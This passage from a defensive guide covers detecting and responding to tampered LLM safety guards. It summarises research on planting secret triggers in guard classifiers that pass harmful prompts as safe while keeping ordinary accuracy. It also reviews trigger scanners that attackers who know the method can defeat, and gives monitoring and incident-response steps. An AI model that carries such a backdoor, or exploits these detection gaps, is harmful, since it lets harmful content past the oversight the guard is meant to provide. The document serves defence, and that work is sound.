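Public benchmarks are a poor source of test inputs. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The best, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, labelled 85.3% correctly. All ten did substantially worse on new attacks than on prompts from public benchmarks. Someone who tampers with a guard can also check it against the public prompts first. The company should therefore write at least some of its own test inputs and keep them private.

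The test is most sensitive at a restart, when the same files should produce almost exactly the same scores as before. If the scores change, the operator can compare the file hashes and run the reviewed copy on a separate machine. If the files match and the reviewed copy also gives the new scores, the likely cause is a changed library or driver. If the files differ and nobody at the company changed them, the operator should treat the guard as compromised.

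An update is harder to judge because even a legitimate new version changes some verdicts. If it changes six of 300, three more caused by tampering wouldn't stand out, so someone has to read each changed verdict.

### Guards that respond to a secret trigger

Tests like these will almost certainly miss a guard that misbehaves only when a message contains a secret word or phrase. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one in a million ordinary messages, the chance that at least one of 300 test inputs contains it is about 0.03%.

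Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. One of the small language models studied in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10^18 four-token phrases. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 185,000 years.

Researchers have planted triggers in guards without reducing their ordinary accuracy, so checking only that accuracy can miss a compromise. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a one-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Its accuracy was 92.72% before the change and 92.74% after it, but the share of harmful inputs containing the trigger that it passed as safe rose from 45% to 83%.

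Skilled testers might not notice such a change either. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect requests for help with biological harm. Their triggers worked almost every time. In some versions, the classifier's resistance to other attacks fell so little that they think red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, would probably miss the difference.

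Researchers repeated the experiment with training data for an internal Anthropic classifier. One altered version let through all 100 harmful test messages that contained the trigger, but did not miss many more of the other attacks. The tests used fixed sets of attacks, and human testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed more.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, planted triggers in six general language models that they had set up to answer "safe" or "unsafe". When the trigger was present, the strongest altered versions of five models labelled between 70% and 100% of harmful prompts "safe", and the strongest version of the sixth labelled 15% "safe". Without the trigger, the altered models labelled between 0% and 14% "safe".

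### Tools that search for triggers

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that looks for triggers and needs no advance information about them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models often memorise the examples that taught them a trigger. The scanner makes a model generate text, collects recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often works.

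The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a trigger producing one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

None of the models in that test was a guard. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the method suits most GPT-like models and that the researchers have not tried it on models that also handle images. PIGuard is not GPT-like, and Llama Guard 4 handles images. The scanner looks partly for triggers that make a model's output unusually predictable. This clue may be weaker for a guard that answers with one word, because its output is already predictable.

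Bullwinkel and colleagues also concentrated on fixed phrases, but a trigger can be a topic instead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues searched more directly, adding each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, which an operator who doesn't know it can't do. The search is also slow, taking about 50 hours to collect 3.6 million verdicts at 20 a second. Methods that calculated likely triggers from the model's internal responses never found the planted one.

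In one of the altered safety classifiers, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger didn't stand out. An operator who saw that result would still have good reason to reject the guard.

Khilar's method reads the weights without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary tests, on models with roughly 360 million parameters. The operator needs the original base model and about five clean versions trained from it, which may be hard to find for a guard. When Khilar simulated attackers who knew how the method worked, the method found none of 16 triggers in one test and neither of two in another.

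Khilar also summarises proofs that some kinds of network can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. The proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly, which a dishonest publisher could do.

False alarms are a problem for some of these tools. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models during its development. The scanner rated four of the five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also rated all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of the 22.

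An alarm from one of these tools is worth investigating, but a clean result from any of them is only weak evidence that a guard is safe. Defenders may sometimes be able to remove a trigger without knowing what it is. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of an altered scoring model with those of another model trained from the same base, and the trigger's success rate fell from 93.8% to zero. They don't report the same test on Llama Guard.

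### A second guard on live traffic

A second guard from a different publisher protects better against a secret trigger, because a trigger planted in one guard is unlikely to affect the other. Suppose the second guard catches 85% of harmful messages, with or without the trigger. An attacker who knows the trigger then gets only 15% past both guards, even though nobody at the company knows the phrase.

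This works only if the two guards have different origins. OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 and Qwen3Guard have different publishers, but both build on Qwen3, so a backdoor in that base model could affect both.

Using two guards and blocking a message when either one flags it also blocks more harmless messages. If each guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and their mistakes are independent, the pair will block about 2%. The extra delay is small if both guards check the message at the same time.

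A cheaper option is to run the second guard later, on a random 5% of the messages that the first one passed. The chance of catching one particular harmful message is then 5% × 85%, or about 4%. If the attacker sends 50, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0425)^50 ≈ 89%

Sampling can't prevent the harm, but it can reveal repeated abuse.

Two guards can disagree even if neither has been tampered with. If each is right on 85% of difficult prompts, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about a quarter of those prompts (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%). The operator should record the normal disagreement rate and investigate changes. The most useful cases to read are those that the first guard marks safe with high confidence and the second marks unsafe with high confidence. If several contain the same odd phrase, an engineer can add it to known harmful inputs and see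 whether the verdicts change.

### Block rates

Monitoring the block rate can reveal a large failure between restarts. The company in the earlier example receives 100,000 messages a day and normally blocks 500, or about 20 an hour. If the guard stops blocking anything, an alert could go off within an hour. But missing an extra 1% of harmful messages would lower the daily total by only five, and random variation can easily move it by 40.

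Counts by topic can show changes that the total hides. Huang, Chang and colleagues (*Rapid Poison*, 2026) tampered with Llama Guard 4 so that it wrongly blocked harmless questions in chosen subjects, such as law. It blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions in those subjects and 4.7% in others. At this company, 4.7% would mean about 4,700 wrong blocks a day, which would be obvious.

Suppose instead that the tampering affected only one subject, with 100 messages a day. The company's total would rise from 500 to about 578, which could look like a busy day, but the count for that subject would jump from almost none to about 78. The operator should therefore keep separate counts by subject and language, and compare them with counts from the same weekday in earlier weeks. Customer complaints about refusals are also evidence.

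### Whether this has happened to a deployed guard

No one has publicly documented a case of tampering with a deployed guard model's verdicts. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that hidden changes to a model's behaviour have "already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which a model spread false information.

The closest known attacks used malicious GGUF chat models with altered templates, which Düzgün reported in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that three of the models reacted whenever a user typed "What is". Ordinary test questions would often contain that phrase.

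The lack of known cases is only limited reassurance, because a company that never tests its guard would probably not find out.

### The response, in order

A failed test, a blocked connection in the firewall log or a public warning about a package can all be reasons to act. HiddenLayer published advice for people who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows, and most of it also applies to a guard server:

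1. Isolate the service. Disconnect it from the network, and copy its memory and disk as evidence before wiping anything. Nobody should log in to other systems from that machine.
2. Make the chatbot fail closed, or switch to a reserve guard that doesn't use the suspect files or packages.
3. Rebuild the server instead of cleaning it. Wipe the machine and install a verified image from before the compromise, and delete bad copies from caches and mirrors.
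4. Replace every credential that the suspect code could reach.
5. Work out which versions ran, on which machines and when.
6. Re-screen the traffic from that period with a different guard.
7. Notify the people and authorities affected.

Some legal deadlines start when the company becomes aware of a breach, so someone should begin preparing the notifications during the first step.

#### Credentials

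Replacing a credential means cancelling the old one as well as issuing a new one. The credentials to replace include hub tokens, cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and Kubernetes tokens. HiddenLayer adds browser session cookies, because a thief can use them to enter an account without the password or a second login check. Staff should make these changes from a clean machine, or the malware could capture the new credentials too.

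The search should include laptops where engineers only tried the guard. One attempt to load it may have been enough to compromise a laptop, as with the AI-built fake models that ThreatRoundup described. If the company misses a single token when revoking credentials, the attackers can get back in, as happened to Ultralytics in 2024. If customers typed passwords into the chat, the company should tell them to change those passwords too.

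#### Versions and dates

The affected period starts when the suspect version first ran, which may be weeks before anyone noticed a problem. The operator can reconstruct this period most easily if the chatbot's log stores the guard's commit hash and container image hash with every verdict. Provenance records can help trace a bad release to its build. If the records are incomplete, it is safest to assume the period began when the suspect files first reached the company.

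HiddenLayer also recommends searching old network logs for connections to the attackers' known addresses. This can identify other affected machines, including some missing from the inventory.

#### Re-screening past traffic

The company should re-screen its past traffic even if the known malware only stole credentials, because hostile code in the guard could also have changed verdicts. It should use the chatbot's own logs for this, since the hostile code may have altered the guard's logs.

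At 100,000 messages a day, a ten-day compromise covers a million messages. A reserve guard that gives 20 verdicts a second would take about 14 hours to check them, and about as long again to check the replies. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, staff will also have about 10,000 false alarms to review, which would take more than 160 hours at a minute each.

Investigators could start with conversations in which the chatbot used a tool, paid a refund or displayed private data. If they know the trigger, they can search for it directly. They should also check what the guard blocked, since it may have refused legitimate customers.

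The company can re-screen only the conversations it has kept. If it deletes them after seven days, those from the first three days of a ten-day compromise will be gone. Keeping them longer would help, but it also gives a thief more to steal and may conflict with privacy rules.

#### Reporting duties

The duties depend on where the company operates and what the attackers reached. These are some of the main ones in the EU, with California as a US example:

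| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | To the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely; to the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
| National laws under the EU's NIS2 directive | Important organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | For significant incidents, a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later |
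| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Since September 11, 2026, a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, for severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| California's breach law | Businesses that hold certain personal data about residents | To the residents within 30 days of discovering the breach, with limited exceptions |

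In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rule applies. A company that processes conversations for another business must also tell that business about a breach without undue delay.

The GDPR's rules on personal data breaches apply if a false verdict let the chatbot show one customer another customer's medical records, or if the bundled code copied conversations to an attacker. They probably don't apply if the guard only let through an insulting reply. Firewall records can help the company find out whether any data left the server.

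The company should also report the compromise to the guard's publisher and to the hub or package index that supplied the files, and include the files' hashes. Other operators can then search for the same files on their own servers.
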